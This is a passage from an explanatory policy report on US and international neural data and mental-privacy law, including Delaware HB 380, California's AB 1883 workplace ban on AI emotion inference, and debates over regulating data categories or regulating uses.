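Dana's lawyer might argue that the app has in effect revealed neural data, the new category, because a mood is a state of the nervous system. This argument is unlikely to work because neural data are a kind of information, not a fact about a person. An app that has only processed a voice has not revealed a brain recording. If the argument did work, nearly every statement about what someone wants or feels would be sensitive data.

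The health category is the better route. If the app follows Dana's voice for three months and flags probable depression, the conclusion identifies a health condition, and the company needs her consent. A harder case would be a company that sells a "low mood" score, which it never describes as a sign of illness, to a buyer who treats it as one. Because the test depends on use, the seller could say that it only reported a mood. HB 380 partly closes this gap by extending the act to third parties that acquire personal data, so the buyer would need consent for its own use.

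European law is stricter on this point. The EU's Court of Justice treats data as sensitive if they can indirectly disclose a sensitive trait, even if the company never meant to find it. Under Delaware's test, a company can store months of mood estimates as ordinary data as long as it does not use them to identify an illness. Dana at least gains the right to see any inferences the company has drawn about her. Her headband does not raise this problem because the company has to process neural data to produce a focus score.

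### Delaware's limits on sale

Delaware's rule on selling sensitive data is much tighter than Vermont's. A company may sell them only if all of these are true:

- the disclosure is strictly necessary to provide or maintain a product that the consumer affirmatively requested;
- the company has given clear notice before the sale;
- the consumer has consented;
- the company keeps a record of the consent for five years.

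Under the first condition, the headband company could not sell a customer's recordings to an AI developer to train an EEG model, even if she agreed, because her headband works without the sale. Listing the sale among the company's purposes would not change this. This is probably the strongest protection any of these states gives against neural data becoming training data for outsiders. Two advocacy groups, EPIC and Consumer Reports, had asked legislators for it in EPIC's *Delaware Testimony in Support of H.B. 380*.

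Bublitz disagreed with Yuste and Goering about whether people should be able to sell their own brain recordings. Under Delaware's rule, a volunteer cannot agree to let a company resell her EEG for a fee, at least not the company that recorded it. The rule covers all sensitive data, so it does not depend on any claim that the brain is special.

A company that discloses personal data to a third party must sign a contract that limits the recipient to specified purposes and lets the company step in to stop unauthorised uses. It must also investigate the recipient through questionnaires and document reviews, and do so more thoroughly for more sensitive data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, other states' laws do not typically require this due diligence. If a headband company passed recordings to a specialist to process orders or run diagnostics, these rules would give it a reason and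 a right to check whether the specialist was also training AI on them.

The limits on sale do not affect training by the headband company itself.

### Reports about employees

One part of HB 380 protects people at work, whom most state privacy laws leave out. The act defines a "report" as any communication of personal data, including a summary, a recommendation or an automated decision. Before a company gives a third party a report for use in a decision about someone's job, loan, housing, insurance or health care, it must sign a contract with the recipient that applies if the decision goes against the person. The contract must require the recipient to tell her about the decision, describe the data it relied on, and explain that she can get more information from the company that wrote the report. She can also ask for a human to review the decision, where that is technically feasible and not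 against her interests.

If she asks, the company that supplied the report has 30 days to give her the data it holds on her, the source of that data, and the names of everyone who received a report about her in the past two years. It must also let her correct mistakes.

These rules apply to any kind of data, so they cover a mood score from a video interview as well as one from an EEG headset. Their weak point for Dana is the term "third party". A supplier of meeting software usually works on her employer's instructions, so the employer is the company responsible for the data and not an outside recipient. The rules therefore seem to fit a firm that scores job applicants and sells the results better than software that an employer runs on its own staff. They also regulate how an employer uses a mood score but don't stop anyone from producing one.

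### California's two prohibitions

California took the more direct approach. AB 1883, by Assemblymember Isaac Bryan, became law on 30 September 2026. The final text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces, bars employers from using a workplace surveillance tool with AI on employees for either of two things:

1. recognising someone's emotional state, or "making inferences or predictions about" it;
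2. gathering neural data.

A workplace surveillance tool is any system or device that collects employees' data, communications, behaviour or biometrics by means other than direct human observation. The law covers private employers, the state, cities, school districts and the University of California. It has no exception for employees who consent. It uses SB 1223's definition of neural data, which includes data from the peripheral nervous system but excludes inferences from nonneural information.

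That last exclusion matters little here because the first prohibition applies independently. It applies whether the software uses a face, a voice, a heart rate or a typed message, whereas the European Commission reads the EU's workplace ban as limited to biometric data. If Dana works in California, her employer may not use the meeting software to infer her mood from any of its three sources.

Bryan's first draft had a limit like the EU's, defining emotion recognition as the analysis of a worker's "biometric data and physical state", with facial expression, tone of voice, gait, heart rate and skin conductance as examples. An April amendment replaced the definition with a reference to inferences about emotional state, one of the few changes that made the bill broader.

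The law does not define "emotional state". Irritation and boredom seem clearly covered, but an "engagement" score is debatable, and so is tiredness, which EU law treats as a physical state. The definition would not matter for an employer that handed out brain-sensing devices such as EEG headbands with AI software, because collecting the signals would break the second prohibition.

Taken literally, the second prohibition may cover too much. For example, a warehouse might give its staff wristbands like Meta's so that they can control a display while holding a parcel. If muscle signals count as neural data, which is uncertain in California, the employer would be using AI to collect neural data from employees. An employer that bought a brain-computer interface for a paralysed employee would have the same problem, because the law has no medical exception. A court could reasonably find that a tool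 the employee uses to give commands is not surveillance, but the definition is broad enough to make employers cautious.

### The exemptions

Employers may still use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". They may also use one when developing aircraft for national airspace, or products for national security, military, space or defence purposes, if a federal statute, regulation or binding contract makes the tool reasonably necessary.

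The safety exemption became much wider as the bill moved through the legislature. Until July it excluded any tool whose AI made predictions from a worker's emotions, gait or neural data, so an employer could not have used it to justify an EEG helmet. The final version dropped that exclusion, so an employer could probably monitor a crane operator's brainwaves for drowsiness, and might try to justify reading the mood of office staff as a way to prevent violence. The law does not require the employer to show that the danger is specific or that a less intrusive method would fail, both of which the European Commission expects under the EU ban.

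### How the bill shrank

CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) records each version of the bill, and the main changes were these:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 February | First text. Bans tools with emotion, face or gait recognition or neural data collection, and tools that infer union activity or protected traits such as disability. Workers can sue |
| 13 April | Emotion ban no longer limited to biometric and physical data |
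| 18 May | Ban on face recognition narrowed to inferences used for firing or discipline. Federal exemption added |
| 2 July | Rules on faces, gait, protected traits and union activity removed. The two remaining bans apply only to tools with AI. Safety exemption widened |
| 13 August | Independent contractors and the right to sue removed |
| 21 August | Ban applies to using a tool "for" these ends, no longer to any tool "capable of" them. Labor Commissioner may enforce the law but no longer has to |

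The most important rule dropped from AB 1883 was probably the one on inferring protected traits and activities. Bryan had cited a product that calculates a "union vulnerability index" from employee surveys and other information. AB 1883 does not stop an employer from using the product unless it works by inferring emotions.

The change of wording on 21 August attracted less notice but could matter more for meeting software. Under the July text, an employer would have broken the law by monitoring staff with software that could detect moods, even if nobody had switched that feature on. Now an inspector has to show that the employer used the feature, and the employer or the supplier will hold most of the evidence.

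### Can an employee sue?

Published accounts of AB 1883 disagree on whether employees can sue under it. GovBuddy's summary states that they can, but the bill text on the same page does not give them that right. The California Farm Bureau told members in September, in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026), that the bill created a private right of action. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reported that amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee had removed that right.

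The hospital association is right. Section 1582 of the Labor Code gives enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, and it mentions civil actions only in connection with them. Earlier drafts included a paragraph letting a worker or her union sue for damages, but the Senate deleted it, according to the legislature's final analysis from August 2026.

The confusion may come partly from a sentence that remained after the cuts. Under section 1582(d)(2), "an employee, the Labor Commissioner, or a public prosecutor may recover a penalty", either as a payment to the employee or as a civil penalty, but not both. Read with the rest of the section, this seems to determine who gets the money, not to create a new kind of lawsuit. Employees may also be able to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them sue on the state's behalf for many civil penalties under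 the Labor Code, and AB 1883 is part of that code. Nobody has yet tested whether the Act applies here.

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation. In an action by the commissioner or a prosecutor, a court can also issue an injunction and award punitive damages and legal fees. The law does not define a single violation. The first draft set the penalty "per employee", but an April amendment removed those words. If an employer runs mood software in daily meetings with 200 staff, the maximum could be $500 or many thousands of times that, depending on whether a court counts tools, people or meetings.

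The law's effect may also depend on funding, because the Labor Commissioner is free not to act. The commissioner's office mainly deals with unpaid wages and retaliation, and the Senate Appropriations Committee estimated that the new enforcement work would cost it about $2.5 million a year.

### The arguments over AB 1883

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. Unions argued that AI monitoring differs from a supervisor watching a camera because it never stops and because it produces conclusions, not just footage. Those conclusions may be wrong, for instance if a system trained on biased examples labels some people's ordinary speech "aggressive". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the targeted practices as "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable".

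Bryan's main example came from call centres. Software from Cogito, now part of Verint, monitored whether workers handling calls for the insurers MetLife and Humana sounded happy and receptive, and sent supervisors a report on who had received the most suggestions. His only evidence on neural data was marketing from Emotiv, which offered employers a better return on investment from understanding workers' "true mental and cognitive state". He therefore had much better evidence that employers already analyse emotions in workers' voices than that they collect neural data.

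Business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to a blanket ban. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), an analysis of the bill's May version, lists the uses they wanted to protect: in-vehicle systems that detect unsafe driving, gait analysis for organising a warehouse, cameras that spot theft, and tools that flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. The County of Fresno warned that the bill would hamper its response to threats of workplace violence and expose it to lawsuits.

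The later amendments resolved most of the employers' objections. The law no longer mentions gait, the safety exemption should cover dangerous driving, and workers have lost their own right to sue. A camera that spots someone hiding goods, or a filter that catches insults, does not need to infer an emotion. Employers can still object that "emotional state" is vague. The Assembly's analysis gave the example of a security camera that can detect a person's unease.

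As an alternative, the Chamber suggested allowing the tools but restricting their use in firing or disciplining people. That would not have helped the call centre workers much, because software that scores cheerfulness all day pressures them to act cheerful even if no one loses a job over the score. The Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 9, and the Assembly approved the final version by 56 to 8.

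AB 1883 does little to restrict AI training. It stops employers from collecting neural data, which removes one source of recordings, but it does not regulate their suppliers. A supplier could apparently still use recordings of Californian meetings to develop a mood classifier for customers elsewhere, subject to the state's general privacy rules. The law also does not address persuasion, although an employer that cannot infer its staff's moods will find it harder to time its messages to them.

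### Other states and Congress

Cooley counted Vermont as the fifth state to protect neural data, after California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana. Koley Jessen counted it as the fourth, presumably because Montana's rules are in a genetic privacy act. Adding Delaware to Cooley's count makes at least six. Other states may follow by amending their general privacy laws. The Future of Privacy Forum counts 23 states with such laws, more than half of which have already amended them, and adding neural data to a list of sensitive data is an easy change. South Dakota, Connecticut and Vermont also passed laws on consumer genetic testing in 2026, and Montana had extended a law of this kind to cover neurotechnology.

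Congress could undo much of this, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. It can let states adopt stricter rules, as HIPAA does for medical records, or forbid them. The proposed SECURE Data Act would forbid them, according to EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026). EPIC, which campaigns for stronger privacy law, calls the bill's preemption clause "extraordinarily broad" and argues that it would prevent states like Delaware from adding protections as technology changes.

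If Congress passed such a clause, the neural data rules in state privacy acts would be the most exposed, because they are part of the general consumer privacy laws that a federal privacy act would replace. Dana's protection would then depend on whether the federal act itself covered neural data and inferences. AB 1883 might survive because it is a labour law rather than a consumer privacy law, but that would depend on the exact wording of the clause. Vermont's H.814 would be least affected, as it imposes no duties for a federal law to displace. Like the MIND Act, the SECURE Data Act will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

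## Autumn 2026: regulate neural data, or the uses of any data?

By October 2026 at least six US states had written neural data into their laws, and most of these rules depend on where the information came from. If electrodes on Dana's forehead produce her focus score, the score is probably neural data, but most of these statutes would treat the same score as ordinary personal data if a company worked it out from her pulse and eye movements. That autumn, critics argued that the law should instead regulate what companies do with information about someone's mind, whatever its source.

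### Solove's objection

The broadest version comes from Solove (2026), a privacy scholar at George Washington University. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, he accepts that the law should protect neural data but thinks this is far from enough, because companies can learn so much about mental activity from other data. He also faults many definitions for covering only the central nervous system. That is true of Connecticut and Vermont, but California, Colorado and Montana include the peripheral nerves. Dana's meeting software falls outside all five definitions.

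Later that month, *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) extended the argument to privacy law in general. Most statutes rely on a company describing the data it collects and the customer then agreeing or objecting, but that description doesn't cover inferences. Solove's example is Target, a US retailer that used purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins to identify pregnant shoppers, who thought they were revealing only that they had bought lotion.

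Inference also undermines the lists of sensitive data. If software can derive a health condition from a shopping basket, legislators can either leave inferences out, which lets companies obtain the protected fact without using protected data, or treat all data that permit such an inference as sensitive, which covers almost everything. The EU's Court of Justice has moved towards the second option, which is why the status of raw EEG under the GDPR remains unsettled.

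Solove's earlier article, *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), proposed dropping the sensitive categories and regulating each use according to its harm and risk. The World Economic Forum (2025) similarly advised governments to write rules that protect against harmful inferences "regardless of the data source". Victory also urged lawmakers to be clear about which uses or outcomes concern them, and warned that laws built around the nervous system encourage exaggerated ideas of what the devices can do.

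### Cognitive biometrics

Patrick Magee, Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany had suggested a middle course in *Beyond Neural Data* (*Neuron*, 2024). They wanted the law to protect "cognitive biometric data", meaning neural data plus other biometric and biosensor data that can be used to infer mental states. Heart rate, eye movements and skin conductance would qualify. The MIND Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, has a similar list.

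The definition would cover the data from Dana's headband and from most of her meeting software, since her voice, her face and the rhythm of her typing are all biometric. It would not cover the words she types, her purchases or her browsing, which Solove worries about most. UNESCO's Recommendation goes further and covers any non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states.

A rule protecting cognitive biometrics has a practical advantage over a rule about all inferences, because an inspector can see which sensors a product contains. But it covers data that can reveal a mental state, even if nobody uses them that way. A running watch records heart rate, which can help reveal stress, so on a strict reading a jogger's training log would get the same protection as an EEG. A legislature could avoid this by protecting such data only when a company uses them to infer a mental state, but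 enforcement would then require proof of that use, as it would under Solove's approach.

### How much do other data reveal?

The case against a separate legal category for neural data rests on the empirical claim that AI can infer mental states from ordinary data about as well as from brain signals. Solove supports this claim with studies in which researchers used Facebook likes to correctly infer people's race 95 percent of the time, their political party 85 percent of the time and their drug use 65 percent of the time.

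These figures come from a 2013 study of about 58,000 volunteers by Michal Kosinski and colleagues, and they are less impressive than they sound. They measure how often a model could tell apart two users, one from each group, so guessing would score 50 percent. The model did well on race and party, which are stable and shape what people like. It did much worse on a question about the mind, how satisfied people were with their lives. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.17 with people's own answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

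Language models have made such inferences cheaper, since a company no longer needs to train a model for each trait. In 2024 Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate people on the five standard personality traits from their Facebook posts. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own questionnaires, which is about as accurate as models built for the purpose but explains only about 8 percent of the variation in the questionnaire scores. The newest language models are several generations ahead and probably do better.

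In 2018, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues tried to detect depression from the Facebook posts of 683 hospital patients, which they compared with the patients' medical records. They used only what the depressed patients had written before their diagnosis. On the same pairwise measure as the Kosinski study, their model scored 0.69, about as good as a screening questionnaire.

A score of 0.69 corresponds very roughly to a test that catches 60 percent of depressed people and wrongly flags a third of the others. If an employer ran such a test on 1,000 staff, of whom 80 were depressed, it would flag 48 of the 80 and about 300 of the others, so only about one in seven of the people flagged would be depressed.

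How well phone data predicts mental health varies with the people tested. In 2021 Sandrine Müller and colleagues tried to detect depression from GPS records. Their method scored 0.82 on 57 students but only 0.57 on 5,262 people from across the United States, barely better than guessing. In 2025 Whitney Ringwald and colleagues collected 15 days of smartphone sensor data from 557 adults and found modest links between the data and most of the main kinds of psychiatric symptom.

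Few experiments compare brain signals with other data on the same people and the same task. In one of the best known, from 2012, Sander Koelstra and colleagues showed 32 volunteers 40 one-minute music videos while recording signals from their brains and bodies. They then used software to predict each person's rating of each video from 32 EEG electrodes, from bodily signals such as skin conductance, breathing and pulse, or from an automatic analysis of the video itself. Guessing scores about 0.5.

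| What the software used | Excited or calm | Pleasant or unpleasant | Liked or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Signals from the body | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| The video itself | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

EEG predicted excitement better than other bodily signals did, but it predicted the other two ratings less well. Analyzing the video did at least as well as both, without any sensor on the viewer. Later papers report much higher scores on these recordings, but often with pieces of the same clip in both the training and test data. Modern decoders would improve on the 2012 figures, though a headband with a few electrodes gets a weaker signal than a 32-electrode cap.

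In December 2026, two neuroscientists offered a reason for such results. *The brain is overrated, part 2* (Cohen and Halassa, 2026) treats an EEG reading as one more indirect measure of attention, like reaction time. Consumer EEG devices often rely on alpha waves, a rhythm of about ten cycles per second, which track attention in some people under some conditions. Cohen and Halassa write that the makers of wearables would drop alpha waves immediately if another measure worked better. They think an everyday device can often infer mental states better from the body than from the scalp. Cohen himself works on brain-computer interfaces.

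Their argument implies that a company able to get the same focus score from a pulse sensor and a camera has one more reason to drop the electrodes if the statutes apply consent rules only to electrodes. Dana would then be no better protected, and she would lose the rights she had over her EEG data.

The evidence therefore supports part of Solove's premise. Ordinary data seem to reveal moods and mental health about as well as consumer EEG does, but neither does it well, and the strongest results are for facts such as race and party affiliation. Inaccurate inferences can still harm people, such as the 300 employees whom the test wrongly flagged.

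### The case for naming neural data

Several works are on the other side, including *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* (2024), which argues that general information privacy law often protects the mind inadequately, and that legislatures should write rules for neural information as they did for genetic information. *Neural Data and Mental Privacy* argues that neural data have unique features that create risks other technological mind-reading does not. It treats this as only the first step in the argument, since existing law might still be able to handle those risks.

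The most important of these features is that a brain signal can carry something a person has never expressed, whereas text and purchase records contain only what someone has typed or bought. In the clearest example, an implant study by Kunz and colleagues, a decoder picked up numbers that two participants were silently counting. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste write that consumer devices measuring signals at the scalp can infer inner language, emotion and sexual orientation, which is more than the decoding results support for a headband. But a law that assumes decoders will not improve would be risky, because companies may keep recordings for years.

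The argument that neural data needs a separate category because people cannot control their brain signals is weaker, since they cannot control their pulse or pupils either. This argument fits cognitive biometrics better than neural data alone. Susser and Cabrera add that people have always inferred each other's mental states from behaviour, mostly without wronging anyone.

Legislators also like to name neural data as a category because such a provision is easy to pass. Vermont's bill on neurological rights lost its enforceable rules before it reached the governor, while a line about neural data in the state's general privacy act survived. Even simple wording can cause problems, as Colorado's identification clause and Montana's definition of "entity" showed.

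The comparison with genetics is useful because the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 both names a category of data and forbids particular uses of it. Health insurers may not base premiums on genetic information, and employers may not use it in hiring or firing. The act counts a family's medical history as genetic information, even though it doesn't come from a laboratory test, because an insurer could use it to guess at someone's genes. A neural data law on the same model would forbid employers to use inferences about a worker's mental state, and would cover heart rate and voice as well as EEG.

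### Use-based rules and basic research

Definitions of neural data differ from state to state, which complicates how laboratories collect, share and reuse recordings and gives scientists their own reason to prefer rules about use. In *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026), written for neuroscientists in The Transmitter, José M. Muñoz of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that use-based rules would protect both researchers and the people they record "without freezing science". He begins with the ruling in the Emotiv case, in which he had contributed to an amicus brief supporting Girardi.

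The ruling partly supports him, because the court asked what Girardi had agreed to. But the use it restricted was scientific research. A law organised around uses will avoid restricting laboratories only if its drafters give research more freedom than advertising and define research so that a company like Emotiv cannot claim the same freedom for product development.

The current statutes probably burden universities less than their varied definitions suggest, because most state privacy acts exempt studies that follow the federal rules on human subjects. Problems are more likely when a company gives recordings to a laboratory. Montana requires separate consent for that transfer. In Delaware, a headband company that gave a university its recordings in return for the analysis might be selling sensitive data, a practice the state will almost entirely forbid from January 2027. A rule about how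 data is used could allow the transfer but prohibit the university from passing the recordings to an advertiser.

### Proving a use

Rules on how data is used are harder to enforce than rules on sensors. After the late change to California's AB 1883, for example, inspectors must prove that an employer used its software to infer emotions, not just that the software could.

Companies can also relabel a use of data. For example, they can report a drop in focus as fatigue, which the EU's AI Act does not treat as an emotion.

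Defenders of use-based rules can point to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which permits consumer reports only for listed purposes and has worked for decades with data of every kind. It works partly because anyone who rejects an applicant because of a report must tell her, so she knows there is something to challenge. Delaware copied that feature for its new rules on reports. But Dana would never get a letter saying that her headband company had waited until she was tired to show her an offer. To police persuasion, a regulator would need access to the company's records of what it showed to whom, and why.

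Training is another difficulty for rules that cover only harmful uses. Developers of general EEG models can pool recordings before choosing a purpose, and such rules do not apply at that stage. A rule on neural data applies from the moment of collection.

The table shows how each approach would handle four cases, assuming a use-based law that forbids employers from inferring moods and sellers from timing offers to a customer's mental state.

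| Case | Neural data as a category | Cognitive biometrics | Use-based law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus score from EEG, shown only to Dana | Covered | Covered | Allowed |
| The same score from pulse and eye movements, used to time offers | Not covered | Covered | Forbidden |
| Mood that her employer infers from her written messages | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Her EEG pooled to train a model with no chosen purpose | Covered | Covered | Not covered until someone uses the model |

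The first and third columns have gaps in different places, so a legislature could use both kinds of rule. AB 1883 already does this on a small scale with two separate bans.

### What the international bodies recommend

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a paper on neurodata governance in October 2026. The paper draws on a study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries, according to LaCasse in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*. The firms generally sort their data into four kinds: physiological data, non-physiological data, supporting data such as device metadata, and "inferred data", which can include a model's conclusions about a person's emotions.

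Christina Michelakaki, an OECD analyst, told a webinar that a single rule for everyone was unlikely to work because companies collect, process and make money from their data in different ways. She wanted rules that reflect the context, purpose and risk of each application. The paper makes five recommendations, including that governments clarify how the law classifies neurodata and which company is responsible for them, support common standards and secure data sharing, and cooperate across borders. The firms complained that classification was uncertain, so a purely use-based system might suit some of them.

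Jared Genser, who co-wrote the 2024 audit of consumer companies and advises the Neurorights Foundation, argued at the time for treating neural data and the inferences drawn from them as sensitive from the start. He noticed that the 16 firms reported dealing with medical device regulators but hardly at all with data protection authorities. If that is typical, regulators would struggle to enforce rules on either neural data or the uses of any data. The UK's data protection regulator plans to consult on neurodata guidance in early 2027.

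In the Ethics Advice Mechanism document, the European Group on Ethics argued in September 2026 that governments should look at "neuro-AI infrastructures" as well as data. These are the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services, business practices and institutions that together collect brain data and reuse them in AI. The group compares their potential to that of large language models, which both draw on and shape their users' thoughts and preferences. It argues that these infrastructures embody political, economic and moral choices, so they pose a different problem from protecting each person's data.

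ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the group's five recommendations:

- define and strengthen the protection of neurodata, and of inferences drawn from them, in EU data protection law;
- make responsible development of brain foundation models possible;
- protect people against disproportionate control where others use neurodata or those inferences in decisions with serious consequences;
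- build public-interest capacity in Europe to govern these infrastructures;
- assess whether existing EU rules are adequate for neuro-AI.

The group addresses both data and uses, but it wants to protect only inferences drawn from neurodata. Under the first and third recommendations, Dana would gain rights over a mood score from her headband but not over the same score from her meeting software.

Other bodies combine the two approaches. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe have a section on special categories of data and another on limits or prohibitions in marketing, law enforcement and high-risk profiling. UN Secretary-General António Guterres reported to the General Assembly in August 2026 on neurotechnology in the justice system. He asked states to give neural data the highest level of legal protection and to prohibit compulsory uses such as brain-based lie detection, according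 to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026).

The Guterres report, which does not bind governments, also warns that state authorities might obtain recordings from consumer devices or use them as evidence. A rule about what a headband company may do with Dana's EEG would not necessarily stop a court from ordering the company to hand it over. Limits on collection and storage would help more, because a company cannot hand over recordings it does not have.
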